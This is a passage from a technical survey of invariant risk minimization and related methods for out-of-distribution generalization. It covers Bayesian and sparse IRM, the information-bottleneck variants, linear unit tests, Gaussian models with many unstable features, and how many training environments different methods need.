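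Bayesian IRM replaces the single best classifier with a distribution over classifiers. For a given representation, it estimates one distribution q from the pooled data and one distribution q_e from each environment, and penalizes the difference in expected log-likelihood,

$$\sum_e\Big(\mathbb{E}_{w\sim q_e}[\ln p(D_e\mid w)]-\mathbb{E}_{w\sim q}[\ln p(D_e\mid w)]\Big),$$

where D_e is the data from environment e. To keep this cheap, the method treats the distributions as Gaussian and obtains each q_e from q by a single gradient step. Lin and colleagues prove that the penalty goes to zero for a representation without unstable features as the sample grows. The harder direction, that it stays positive for a memorizing network, rests on the experiments. If a representation separated the labels widely enough, nearly every classifier drawn from either distribution would fit, and this penalty would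 vanish as well. In practice the network stopped well short of that. Its training accuracy with 10,000 images was 66.7%, almost the same as its test accuracy.

Sparse IRM, by Zhou and colleagues, limits capacity directly by allowing only a fixed number of active network connections from the start of training while minimizing the IRMv1 objective. The table gives test accuracies on Colored MNIST with 50,000 images for networks with increasingly wide hidden layers.

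| Method | 64 units | 160 | 390 | 640 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.9% | 20.2% | 22.4% | 22.6% |
| Sparse ERM | 15.0% | 20.2% | 23.4% | 23.5% |
| IRMv1 | 59.8% | 68.5% | 63.2% | 60.2% |
| Sparse IRM | 63.5% | 70.0% | 72.5% | 73.6% |
| Oracle | 72.6% | 72.9% | 73.0% | 74.5% |

Zhou and colleagues argue that a sparse network is too small to hold all the unstable and random features, so it has to find the stable ones. The row for sparse ERM counts against this explanation, because colour is a single simple feature that fits easily into a sparse network, and sparse ERM relies on it as heavily as ordinary ERM does. It seems more likely that sparsity stops the network from memorizing labels, so the penalty stays large enough to act against colour. A new classifier could recover the colour from the internal representation of an IRMv1 network 89% of the time, but from that of a sparse network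 only 50% of the time, which is chance.

The advantage also holds for ResNet-18, which has over ten million weights. One of the two datasets places objects on coloured backgrounds, and the other joins a small photograph to a handwritten digit that serves as the shortcut. Both have 10% label noise.

| Method | Objects on colours | Photograph and digit |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 51.6% | 39.5% |
| IRMv1 | 72.5% | 51.3% |
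| Bayesian IRM | 78.1% | 59.3% |
| Sparse IRM | 87.4% | 63.9% |
| Oracle | 87.9% | 83.7% |

Zhou and colleagues also give a proof, for their linear model, that the stable inputs have the lowest loss among all sets of at most K inputs, where K is the true number of stable inputs. The number of examples this takes grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs. *Computationally Efficient Methods for Invariant Feature Selection with Sparsity* (2025) describes its own finite-sample analysis of the sparse formulation as the "first correct" one, which implies a flaw in the original proof. Zhou and colleagues' experiments do not depend on the theorem.

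### When the stable feature determines the label

*Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) calls a stable feature *fully informative* if, in every environment, the label is independent of the rest of the input given that feature. The feature is *partially informative* if the rest of the input still helps predict the label in some environment. For example, if people label photographs of cows by looking at the animal, the background adds nothing to what the animal's shape reveals about the label, so the shape is fully informative. The definition allows label noise, provided the noise does not affect the input. In the original Colored MNIST, the digit is only partially informative because the colour depends on the label after its random flips.

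The simplest fully informative case is the two-bit model with α = 0, where X₁ always equals Y. Under squared loss this causes no problem, because X₁ is the only function of the two bits with zero risk. The paper's theorems use classification error instead, and under that loss every predictor w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ with w₁ greater than |w₂| makes no errors in any environment. All of these predictors satisfy the exact constraint, and adding environments excludes none of them. For example, X₁ + 0.9·X₂ makes no errors as long as X₂ is ±1, but it can fail if X₂ is −5 at test time.

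Whether a method can succeed therefore depends on whether test values stay within the range seen in training. The paper's results for linear models are below. IB-ERM and IB-IRM are ERM and IRM with an added condition, explained after the results.

| Task | Stable feature | Which test values stay in the training range | Methods with a guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | either kind | not the stable ones | none possible |
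| Classification | fully informative | stable only | IB-ERM, IB-IRM |
| Classification | partially informative | stable only | IB-IRM |
| Classification | fully informative | stable and unstable | all four |
| Classification | partially informative | stable and unstable | IRM, IB-IRM |
| Regression | fully informative | no requirement | all four |
| Regression | partially informative | no requirement | IRM, IB-IRM |

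No algorithm can succeed in the first case because several boundaries separate the training values of the stable features equally well. The data don't determine which one is true, and the boundaries give different predictions outside the training range. Regression doesn't have this problem because the label gives the exact value of the linear function, not just its sign.

The additional condition is an *information bottleneck*. It selects the predictor whose output has the least entropy, a measure of how much the output varies, from those with low enough risk (and, for IB-IRM, an invariant classifier). An unstable feature adds its own variation to the output, so a predictor that drops it has lower entropy. In practice, the method adds γ times the variance of the output to the IRMv1 objective. Variance limits entropy because a Gaussian has the highest entropy for a given variance.

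In the two-bit model one can see exactly why this works. Let A be the size of the output when the bits agree and B its size when they differ, and let p be the average probability that they agree. With a loss ℓ that depends on the margin, the objective without the IRMv1 penalty is

$$p\,\big[\ell(A)+\gamma A^2\big]+(1-p)\,\big[\ell(B)+\gamma B^2\big].$$

The two brackets contain the same function, so A and B have the same best value, and the weight on the unstable bit, (A − B)/2, is zero. Without the variance term, A and B both grow forever. Under exponential loss with p = 0.9, the weight on the unstable bit settles near 1.1, while the weight on the stable bit grows only logarithmically with training time. When IB-ERM has reduced the ratio of the unstable weight to the stable weight to 0.001, the ratio under ERM is still at least 0.09.

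### The linear unit tests

In *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery*, Aubin, Słowik and colleagues (2021) built six small problems to test such claims. Three of the researchers co-invented IRM. Each problem has five stable and five unstable inputs, with 10,000 examples from each of three environments. Three of the problems are the same as the other three, except that a fixed random rotation mixes the inputs. For each method, the team trained linear models with 20 random settings, kept the setting with the lowest validation error in the training environments, and tested it on data with shuffled unstable inputs.

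IRMv1 came close to the oracle only on the regression, where the stable inputs cause the label and the unstable ones are its effects. Its squared errors there were 0.20, 11.98 and 21.27 in the three environments, compared with 0.05, 11.27 and 19.93 for the oracle and 1.62, 14.25 and 24.22 for ERM.

In the cows-and-camels problem, the animal determines the label, but its inputs are a hundred times smaller than those of the background. The background matches the animal in 95%, 97% and 99% of examples. IRMv1 had test errors of 43%, 50% and 42%, while the oracle made no errors. A classifier that used only the background would have errors of 42.8%, 50.0% and 42.2%, so IRMv1 seems to have ignored the animal almost completely.

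Aubin and colleagues point out that with many background inputs, a model can reach zero training error from the background alone, and the penalty then does not rule it out. That cannot have happened with five background inputs and 30,000 examples, because the background indicates the wrong label in 1% to 5% of them. The right classifier has a lower IRMv1 objective here than the background classifier, but a margin of 5 requires weights of about 100 on the animal inputs and only about 1 on the background inputs. Selecting settings by validation error in the training environments would also have favoured a weak penalty.

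In the third problem, each environment shifts the five unstable inputs in its own random direction. With only three environments, some combination of these inputs usually separates the labels perfectly in all of them. IRMv1 did no better than chance (48% to 49% errors). More examples from the same three environments would not fix this, because the failure comes from the distributions themselves.

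*Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck* repeated these tests with the variance term and added image datasets. The table gives accuracies.

| Dataset | Stable feature | ERM | IB-ERM | IRMv1 | IB-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cows and camels, 3 environments | full | 58% | 100% | 55% | 100% |
| Cows and camels, 6 environments | full | 63% | 98% | 54% | 57% |
| Colored MNIST, label from digit alone | full | 60.3% | 71.8% | 61.5% | 71.8% |
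| Colored MNIST, original | partial | 16.8% | 50.2% | 67.0% | 67.7% |
| Terra Incognita | full (assumed) | 49.8% | 56.4% | 54.6% | 54.1% |
| COCO objects | full (assumed) | 22.7% | 31.7% | 18.5% | 25.1% |

The variance term helps most where the theory predicts, and the IRMv1 penalty matters most on the original Colored MNIST. The paper recommends IB-IRM when it is unclear which case applies, since it is the only method with a guarantee in both. Relying on this is risky, because in the second row, with six environments, IB-IRM lost nearly all its advantage on a problem that IB-ERM solved. For cases where IB-IRM lags, the paper suggests tuning the two penalties better.

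### Newer results with large and pretrained models

Bayesian IRM's advantage looks smaller with plentiful data than the tests on small samples suggest. In the ResNet-18 comparison by Yoshida and Slavakis, it led IRMv1 by 1.8 points on Colored MNIST and by 0.6 points on average over the four datasets. On VLCS it scored lower than both IRMv1 and ERM. These results fit the original ones, where the gap was 2.5 points with 50,000 images and 34 points with 5,000.

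The strongest recent results for IRMv1 come from models that cannot memorize their data. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, where IRMv1 beat ERM on all nine reversed test sets, only a linear layer was trained, on 768 features from the pretrained language model DistilBERT. The training sets had 70,000 to 101,000 texts. A linear classifier on 768 features can usually fit arbitrary labels for only about 1,500 examples, so with noisy labels the training loss stayed well above zero and the penalty kept working.

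The same setup also worked on a naturally occurring shortcut. The task was to tell two professions apart from short biographies, with 25% label noise. Gender matched the typical gender of the profession 99% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, and the relation was reversed at test time. Over ten pairs of professions, IRMv1 averaged 78.8% accuracy against 43.4% for ERM, and it was more accurate on every pair. The gain was larger for similar professions (from 28.3% to 72.3%) than for dissimilar ones (from 58.4% to 85.3%), where the text gives ERM more useful information.

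The language model was frozen to isolate the effect of the training objective. The paper warns that IRM may behave differently when a model has enough capacity to satisfy the penalty without generalizing, and it leaves fully fine-tuned language models to future work.

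## Gaussian data with many unstable features

Most of the failures so far depended on a linear classifier, a finite penalty weight λ or too little data. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski describe a failure that requires none of these. They show that when the data has at least as many unstable features as training environments, a predictor that uses some of the unstable features achieves a lower value of even the exact objective than one that uses none.

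### The model

The label Y is +1 or −1, here with equal probability. Each example has d_c stable features z_c and d_e unstable features z_e. Given Y, the stable features are Gaussian with mean Y·μ_c and variance σ_c², and the unstable features are Gaussian with mean Y·μ_e and variance σ_e². The vector μ_e and the number σ_e² change between environments, while μ_c and σ_c² do not. The network's input is a one-to-one function of all these features, and each training environment has unlimited data.

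The features are independent given the label, so their log-odds add up:

$$\log\frac{P_e(Y=1\mid z)}{P_e(Y=-1\mid z)}=\frac{2\,\mu_c\cdot z_c}{\sigma_c^2}+\frac{2\,\mu_e\cdot z_e}{\sigma_e^2}.$$

The first term is the same in every environment. The predictor that outputs only this term is the *stable predictor*, the one IRM should find.

Theorem 5.1 covers the case where the inputs are a linear mixture of the features and the representation is linear too. It has two parts:

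- With more training environments than unstable features, and under some conditions on the means and variances, every linear representation that satisfies the IRM constraint ignores the unstable features, unless its classifier is zero.
- With as many environments as unstable features or fewer, and linearly independent means μ_e, some linear representation satisfies the constraint, uses unstable features and has a lower risk than the stable predictor.

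### A case with two environments

In this example, one stable feature has mean 0.5 and variance 1, so its weight in the log-odds is 1. The example also has two unstable features and two training environments.

| Environment | Means of z₁ and z₂ | Variance of each | Best weights on z₁ and z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8, 0.2 | 1 | 1.6, 0.4 |
| B | 0.5, 1.5 | 2 | 0.5, 1.5 |

The best weights differ between environments, so neither unstable feature satisfies the constraint by itself, but their sum does. In environment A, z₁ + z₂ has mean 1 and variance 2, so its weight in the log-odds is 2 × 1/2 = 1. In environment B, it has mean 2 and variance 4, so its weight is 2 × 2/4 = 1. The predictor z_c + z₁ + z₂ therefore gives the right log-odds for its inputs in both environments.

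The general construction looks for a direction p of length 1 with

$$p\cdot\mu_e=\sigma_e^2\,\tilde\mu\quad\text{for every training environment},$$

where μ̃ is a constant. The feature p·z_e then has mean σ_e²μ̃ and variance σ_e², so its weight is 2μ̃ in every environment. In the example, p is (1, 1)/√2 and μ̃ is 0.707. Each environment contributes one linear equation for p, so a solution exists as long as there are no more environments than unstable features and their means are linearly independent.

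The table gives classification errors, including those in environments where the unstable means have the opposite sign.

| Predictor | A | B | A reversed | B reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z_c | 30.9% | 30.9% | 30.9% | 30.9% |
| z₁ + z₂ | 24.0% | 15.9% | 76.0% | 84.1% |
| z_c + z₁ + z₂ | 19.3% | 13.2% | 61.4% | 74.9% |

The predictor z_c + z₁ + z₂ has zero conditional error at every output in both training environments, so it also satisfies the exact constraint, and a better penalty or a larger λ would not exclude it. The mixed predictor in the two-bit model, by contrast, depends on errors that cancel.

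For linear predictors in this model, the scalar constraint and the exact constraint are the same. Given the label, a linear predictor's output is Gaussian with mean ±m and variance V, so the true log-odds at output v are (2m/V)·v. If the predicted log-odds are wrong, they are wrong by the same factor at every output, and a single multiplier corrects them. Restricting the classifier to one multiplier therefore doesn't change the constraint, so the exact and scalar-constrained objectives agree, and both reject the stable predictor.

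The middle row of the table illustrates Theorem 5.3, which shows that a predictor can satisfy the constraint while ignoring the stable features. With balanced labels, this predictor has a lower error than the stable predictor in every environment where σ_e·μ̃ exceeds the length of μ_c divided by σ_c. In simulations with unstable variances of 1, Rosenfeld and colleagues found that σ_e·μ̃ stayed close to the square root of the difference between the number of unstable features and the number of environments. If the stable means come from a standard Gaussian, the threshold is about √d_c. With 100 unstable features and 10 stable ones, the predictor that uses only unstable features would have the lower error until there were about 90 environments.

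Requiring equal risk excluded the mixed predictor in the two-bit model, but it does not always exclude the wrong predictor here. If σ_e² is the same in every training environment, p·z_e has the same distribution given the label in all of them. The risks are then equal, and the V-REx objective favors the wrong predictor at any penalty weight. Extrapolating the penalty, as Yoshida and Slavakis do, does not help in that case either, because combining identical penalties with weights that sum to one gives the same penalty.

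### How many environments the constraint needs

Counting equations shows where the threshold comes from. Write a linear predictor as f = u·z_c + v·z_e, with one stable feature. Its log-odds are right when its variance is twice its mean, which gives one equation per environment:

$$u^2\sigma_c^2+|v|^2\sigma_e^2=2u\mu_c+2\,v\cdot\mu_e.$$

There are d_e + 1 unknown weights. With d_e environments or fewer, there are more unknowns than equations, and the solutions form a continuous family. With d_e + 2 environments in general position, every solution has v = 0.

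The case in between, with exactly d_e + 1 environments, is less favourable to IRM than Theorem 5.1 implies. For example, suppose one unstable feature has mean 1 and variance 1 in the first environment, and mean 1.5 and variance 4 in the second. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves v = 0 or v = 1/3. With the same stable feature as before, v = 1/3 goes with u = 1.40. This predictor has the right log-odds in both environments. Its errors are 23.6% and 21.9%, compared with 30.9% for the stable predictor. It uses the unstable feature even though there are more environments than unstable features.

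The theorem's formal conditions exclude the case of exactly d_e + 1 environments. They require a certain ratio, built from the means and variances, to differ between two environments, but with d_e + 1 environments that ratio is always the same. Rosenfeld and colleagues describe the exceptions as having measure zero, which is wrong for this number of environments. If the variances are all equal, d_e + 1 environments are still enough, because subtracting the equations forces v to be orthogonal to every difference between means. Otherwise the guarantee starts at d_e + 2. The extra environment hardly matters when d_e is large.

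Their experiment used 3 stable and 6 unstable features. A predictor could reach 71.9% accuracy from the stable features alone, and 99.8% from the unstable ones as long as their relation to the label held. With up to 6 environments, IRM usually did about as well as ERM and, like ERM, collapsed when the means of the unstable features changed sign. With more environments, IRM came close to the stable predictor. Training was unstable, though, and often fell back to the ERM solution unless λ and the learning rate were carefully tuned. A few runs found the stable predictor with only 6 environments.

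A new Gaussian environment generally brings a new equation, whereas more environments of the same kind never helped in the two-bit model.

### Linear general position

Arjovsky and colleagues had already proved a positive result for linear regression. In their setting, the label is a linear function of some stable variables plus noise that is independent of them. The d inputs are linear mixtures of the stable variables and other variables that may be correlated with the noise in any way.

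Suppose a linear representation of rank r has one linear classifier that is optimal in every training environment. Theorem 9 gives a condition under which that classifier is also optimal in every other environment. There must be more than

$$d-r+\frac dr$$

training environments, and they must lie in *linear general position*. This means that for every nonzero vector x, the vectors E_e[XXᵀ]x − E_e[Xε], one for each environment, span more than d − r dimensions (ε is the label noise). Two random halves of one dataset fail this test because their vectors coincide. If the environments do vary, the condition fails only in exceptional cases, and each additional environment removes one degree of freedom from the possible solutions.

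In some settings the relaxation is harmless and also gives the right answer. With enough varied environments, any linear predictor that satisfies the constraint in training satisfies it in every environment, so the relaxed objective cannot favor a predictor that is invariant only in training. Kamath and colleagues point out that this theorem does not cover the two-bit model, because flipping a sign is not the same as adding independent noise.

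The main weakness is the number of environments the formula requires. With 3 stable and 6 unstable variables and a representation of rank 3, it requires more than 9 environments, whereas the Gaussian theorem requires 7 or 8. The requirement also grows with the number of inputs, which for photographs is the number of pixels, even if only a few dozen underlying features generate the pictures. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that the theorem does not specify which rank the IRM objective will produce. Representations of lower rank need more environments, and a representation of rank r = 1 needs more than 2d − 1.

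Arjovsky and colleagues called their theorem pessimistic, since two environments were often enough in their experiments. They suspected that in such problems the mean label given the representation matches across environments only if the representation is the right one. In the Gaussian model, this fails when there are enough unstable features to combine into one whose relation to the label matches across environments.

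### Methods that need fewer environments

In the two-environment example, the mean label given z₁ + z₂ is the same in both environments, but the variance of z₁ + z₂ given the label is 2 in one and 4 in the other. IRM ignores this difference because it compares only the mean label given the representation. A method that compares feature distributions can use it.

*Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2022) proposes two such methods for the same Gaussian model. ISR-Mean averages the positive examples in each environment. These averages differ only along unstable directions, so the directions in which they do not vary are the stable ones. An ordinary classifier trained on those directions is the stable predictor. ISR-Mean requires d_e + 1 environments.

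ISR-Cov uses covariances instead. Let B be the matrix that mixes the unstable features into the inputs. For inputs with the same label, the covariance matrices of two environments differ by

$$(\sigma_1^2-\sigma_2^2)\,BB^{\top}.$$

The stable directions are the ones in which this difference is zero. Two environments are enough to identify them, however many unstable features there are, as long as the variances of those features differ between the environments.

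The need for a linear number of environments is therefore a limitation of IRM when the variances differ. When the variances are all equal, it is a limitation of the data, because with d_e environments or fewer, some combination of unstable features has the same distribution given the label in every training environment. No method can tell that combination apart from a stable feature without further assumptions.

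*Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2023) extends ISR-Mean to more than two classes. If each class has its own unstable means, each class provides its own set of differences between environments, so with k classes the method needs only about d_e/k + 1 environments.

*Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld et al., 2021) drops the assumption that all unstable features have the same variance within an environment. Instead, their covariance matrix is the sum of an arbitrary matrix and a random one. The paper proves that IRM still accepts a predictor built only from unstable features when there are d_e environments or fewer. In the proof, each environment defines an ellipsoid, and except in special cases these ellipsoids meet in an even number of points. The origin is one of those points, so there must be another.

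Their own algorithm divides the environments into small groups and uses a new group in each round. It keeps the largest set of directions whose covariance given the label matches across that group. A combination of unstable features that matches in one group is unlikely to match in the next, so the number of unstable directions falls by a constant factor each round. The number of environments needed therefore grows only with the logarithm of d_e. They also mention a simpler method that needs a constant number of environments, but call it extremely brittle.

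The table compares the requirements for 10 stable and 100 unstable features.

| Method | Environments needed | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| IRM, linear general position | 112 | representation of rank 10 |
| IRM, Gaussian model | 101 or 102 | 101 if all unstable variances are equal |
| ISR-Mean | 101 | varied unstable means |
| ISR-Mean with 10 classes | 11 | separate unstable means for each class |
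| Iterative feature matching | order of log 100 | random variation in the covariances |
| ISR-Cov | 2 | different unstable variances |

Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues ran an experiment with 3 stable and 32 unstable features, training on 3 to 15 environments with 1,000 examples each. Iterative matching had the highest test accuracy at every number of environments. CORAL, an older method that matches feature means and covariances, also needed far fewer environments than IRM or ERM. This is a favourable test, because the data came from nearly the same model that the theorem assumes.

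The reduction comes from the stronger assumption that the stable features have the same distribution given the label in every environment. This assumption fails in the first regression example of Arjovsky and colleagues, where the variance of the causal input changes across environments, so a method that matches covariances would discard that input.

Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, in this model, any linear classifier with high enough accuracy in a training environment is wrong at least half the time when the unstable means change sign. If μ_c has length 0.1 and all features have variance at least 1, the threshold is 58% accuracy, because a linear classifier can only exceed it by getting more of its signal from the unstable features than from the stable ones. This result holds regardless of how the classifier was trained.

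### Nonlinear predictors

With nonlinear predictors, counting equations no longer gives a threshold, because a flexible network can vary its output separately in any region of the input space. Arjovsky and colleagues tried and failed to formulate a nonlinear version of general position.

Theorem 6.1 gives the construction mentioned earlier, which treats the region that the training data occupy differently from everything else. It nearly satisfies the constraint in training but relies on unstable features elsewhere. The construction works for any one-to-one function from features to inputs, since a flexible representation can invert that function.

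In d_e dimensions, the squared distance between an example's unstable features and their mean is usually close to σ_e²d_e. A ball of squared radius εσ_e²d_e around the mean, with ε somewhat above 1, therefore contains almost all the examples. The mean is μ_e for one label and −μ_e for the other, so the construction puts a ball around each for every training environment. The representation replaces the unstable features with zeros inside the balls and outputs all the features elsewhere. The classifier on top has the weights that ERM would choose, so the predictor equals the stable predictor inside the balls and the ERM predictor outside.

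The fraction of training data outside the balls is at most

$$p=\exp\!\big(-\tfrac18\,d_e\min\{\varepsilon-1,(\varepsilon-1)^2\}\big).$$

For ε = 2 and 100 unstable features, the bound p is e^(−12.5), or about 0.0000037. The actual fraction is much smaller, about one in 85 million. With only 10 unstable features, it is about 3%, so the construction depends on having many unstable features.

Only examples outside the balls contribute to the derivative in the penalty, so the penalty scales with p². Rosenfeld and colleagues use the form of IRMv1 with a vector of classifier weights, where the penalty sums one squared derivative per weight. If every unstable feature has variance 1 and a mean of size 0.5, this sum is at most about 0.000000003 in each environment. Multiplying it by λ = 1,000,000 gives at most about 0.003.

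This predictor differs from the stable predictor only outside the balls, a region with probability p. If the ERM predictor has the lower loss there, the training risk falls by an amount proportional to p, while the penalty adds an amount proportional to λp². For any fixed λ, the reduction in risk exceeds the penalty once there are enough unstable features. Both amounts are tiny, however, and a training set with far fewer than 1/p examples would probably contain none from outside the balls.

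At test time, with ε = 2 and variances of 1 in 100 dimensions, an example falls outside a ball when its squared distance from the centre exceeds 200. If the test environment's mean is a distance D from that centre, the squared distance averages D² + 100. When the mean is 15 units from every centre, a shift of only 1.5 standard deviations per feature, the squared distance averages 325 with a standard deviation of about 33, so almost all examples fall outside the balls and receive the ERM predictor.

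### When the unstable correlation reverses

The theorem also gives conditions under which the constructed predictor does worse than chance. The test mean must be far from all the training means and their negatives, and it must equal the negative of a weighted sum of the training means, with large enough weights. The ERM weights must also suit every training environment reasonably well. The predictor's error is then above 97.5% minus the small fraction of test examples that fall inside the balls.

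An exact reversal of one training environment does not meet these conditions. The test mean is then −μ_e, the centre of one of the balls, where the nonlinear predictor uses only the stable features. It therefore still works, whereas the linear predictor z_c + z₁ + z₂ fails. If all the training means are close to one vector b of length 5, the test mean would have to be something like −4b for the nonlinear construction to fail.

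The failure happens sooner when the training environments are spread out. Suppose each unstable mean varies between environments with variance 1. The means of any two environments are then about 14 units apart, and examples from a new environment have an average squared distance of 300 from each training mean. Most of these examples fall outside the balls, even though the new environment comes from the same distribution as the training environments.

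### The reply about overlap

Kamath and colleagues object that the example relies on environments that "barely overlap", so the representation can memorize the training environments. They also cite Ahuja and colleagues' argument that IRM can beat ERM only when the environments overlap substantially.

This description of Theorem 6.1 needs a qualification. The theorem requires that the test environment not overlap with the training data. The training environments may overlap with each other to any degree, and the assumption about the ERM weights is easier to satisfy when they are similar.

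A different and larger problem arises when the training environments share almost no inputs, because the exact constraint then has almost no mean labels to compare.

Suppose there are 100 unstable features, with small means and a variance of 1 in one environment and 4 in the other. The squared length of z_e is then about 100 in the first environment and 400 in the second, and a threshold near 180 identifies the environment for all but a few examples in a million. A predictor could use this threshold to apply the best weights for each example's environment. Its log-odds would be right almost everywhere in both environments, so it would nearly satisfy the exact constraint and have almost the lowest possible risk, while depending on the unstable features as heavily as possible. Unlike the advantage in Theorem 6.1, its advantage in risk does not shrink with p, so the objective would be clearly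 lower for it than for the stable predictor.

Theorem 6.1 is weaker evidence about IRMv1 than one would think from its numbers. It proves that a bad predictor with a tiny penalty exists, but not that training finds one. The accompanying experiment uses linear data. To find such a predictor, a network would have to learn the shape of many balls in a high-dimensional space and then switch to unstable features in a region where it has almost no examples, and doing so would barely improve the objective.

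Rosenfeld and colleagues also extend the theorem to V-REx, since the risks in different environments can differ only through the fraction p. The same construction would work against any objective that averages over training data, if the class of predictors is unrestricted. The theorem shows that a small penalty guarantees nothing about inputs unlike those in training. A network's behavior on those inputs depends on its architecture and how it was trained, which the theorem does not cover.

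### When the exact objective is right

Toyota and Fukumizu (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, ask when the exact objective minimizes the worst risk over all environments, without assuming Gaussian or linear data. They divide the inputs into two blocks and count as an environment every distribution in which the label has one fixed relation to the first block, however the second block behaves.

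They prove that the exact objective succeeds, for squared loss and cross-entropy, if four conditions hold. The training data must cover every value of the first block. The representation must have more dimensions than that block. For squared loss, the block's relation to the label must be continuous, and for cross-entropy, at least two classes must be possible at every value of the block. Every continuous representation that is invariant over the training environments must be invariant over all environments.

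The Gaussian model meets the requirements on coverage and on the labels, and a large enough representation meets the one on dimensions. But z₁ + z₂ violates the last condition, because its relation to the label is the same in A and B but different in other environments. This condition nearly assumes what one would like to prove. For linear models, the theorems on the number of environments give conditions under which something like it holds. Toyota and Fukumizu write that nobody has found sufficient conditions for it in their general setting. They also assume that one can solve the exact objective perfectly, and they do not analyse IRMv1.
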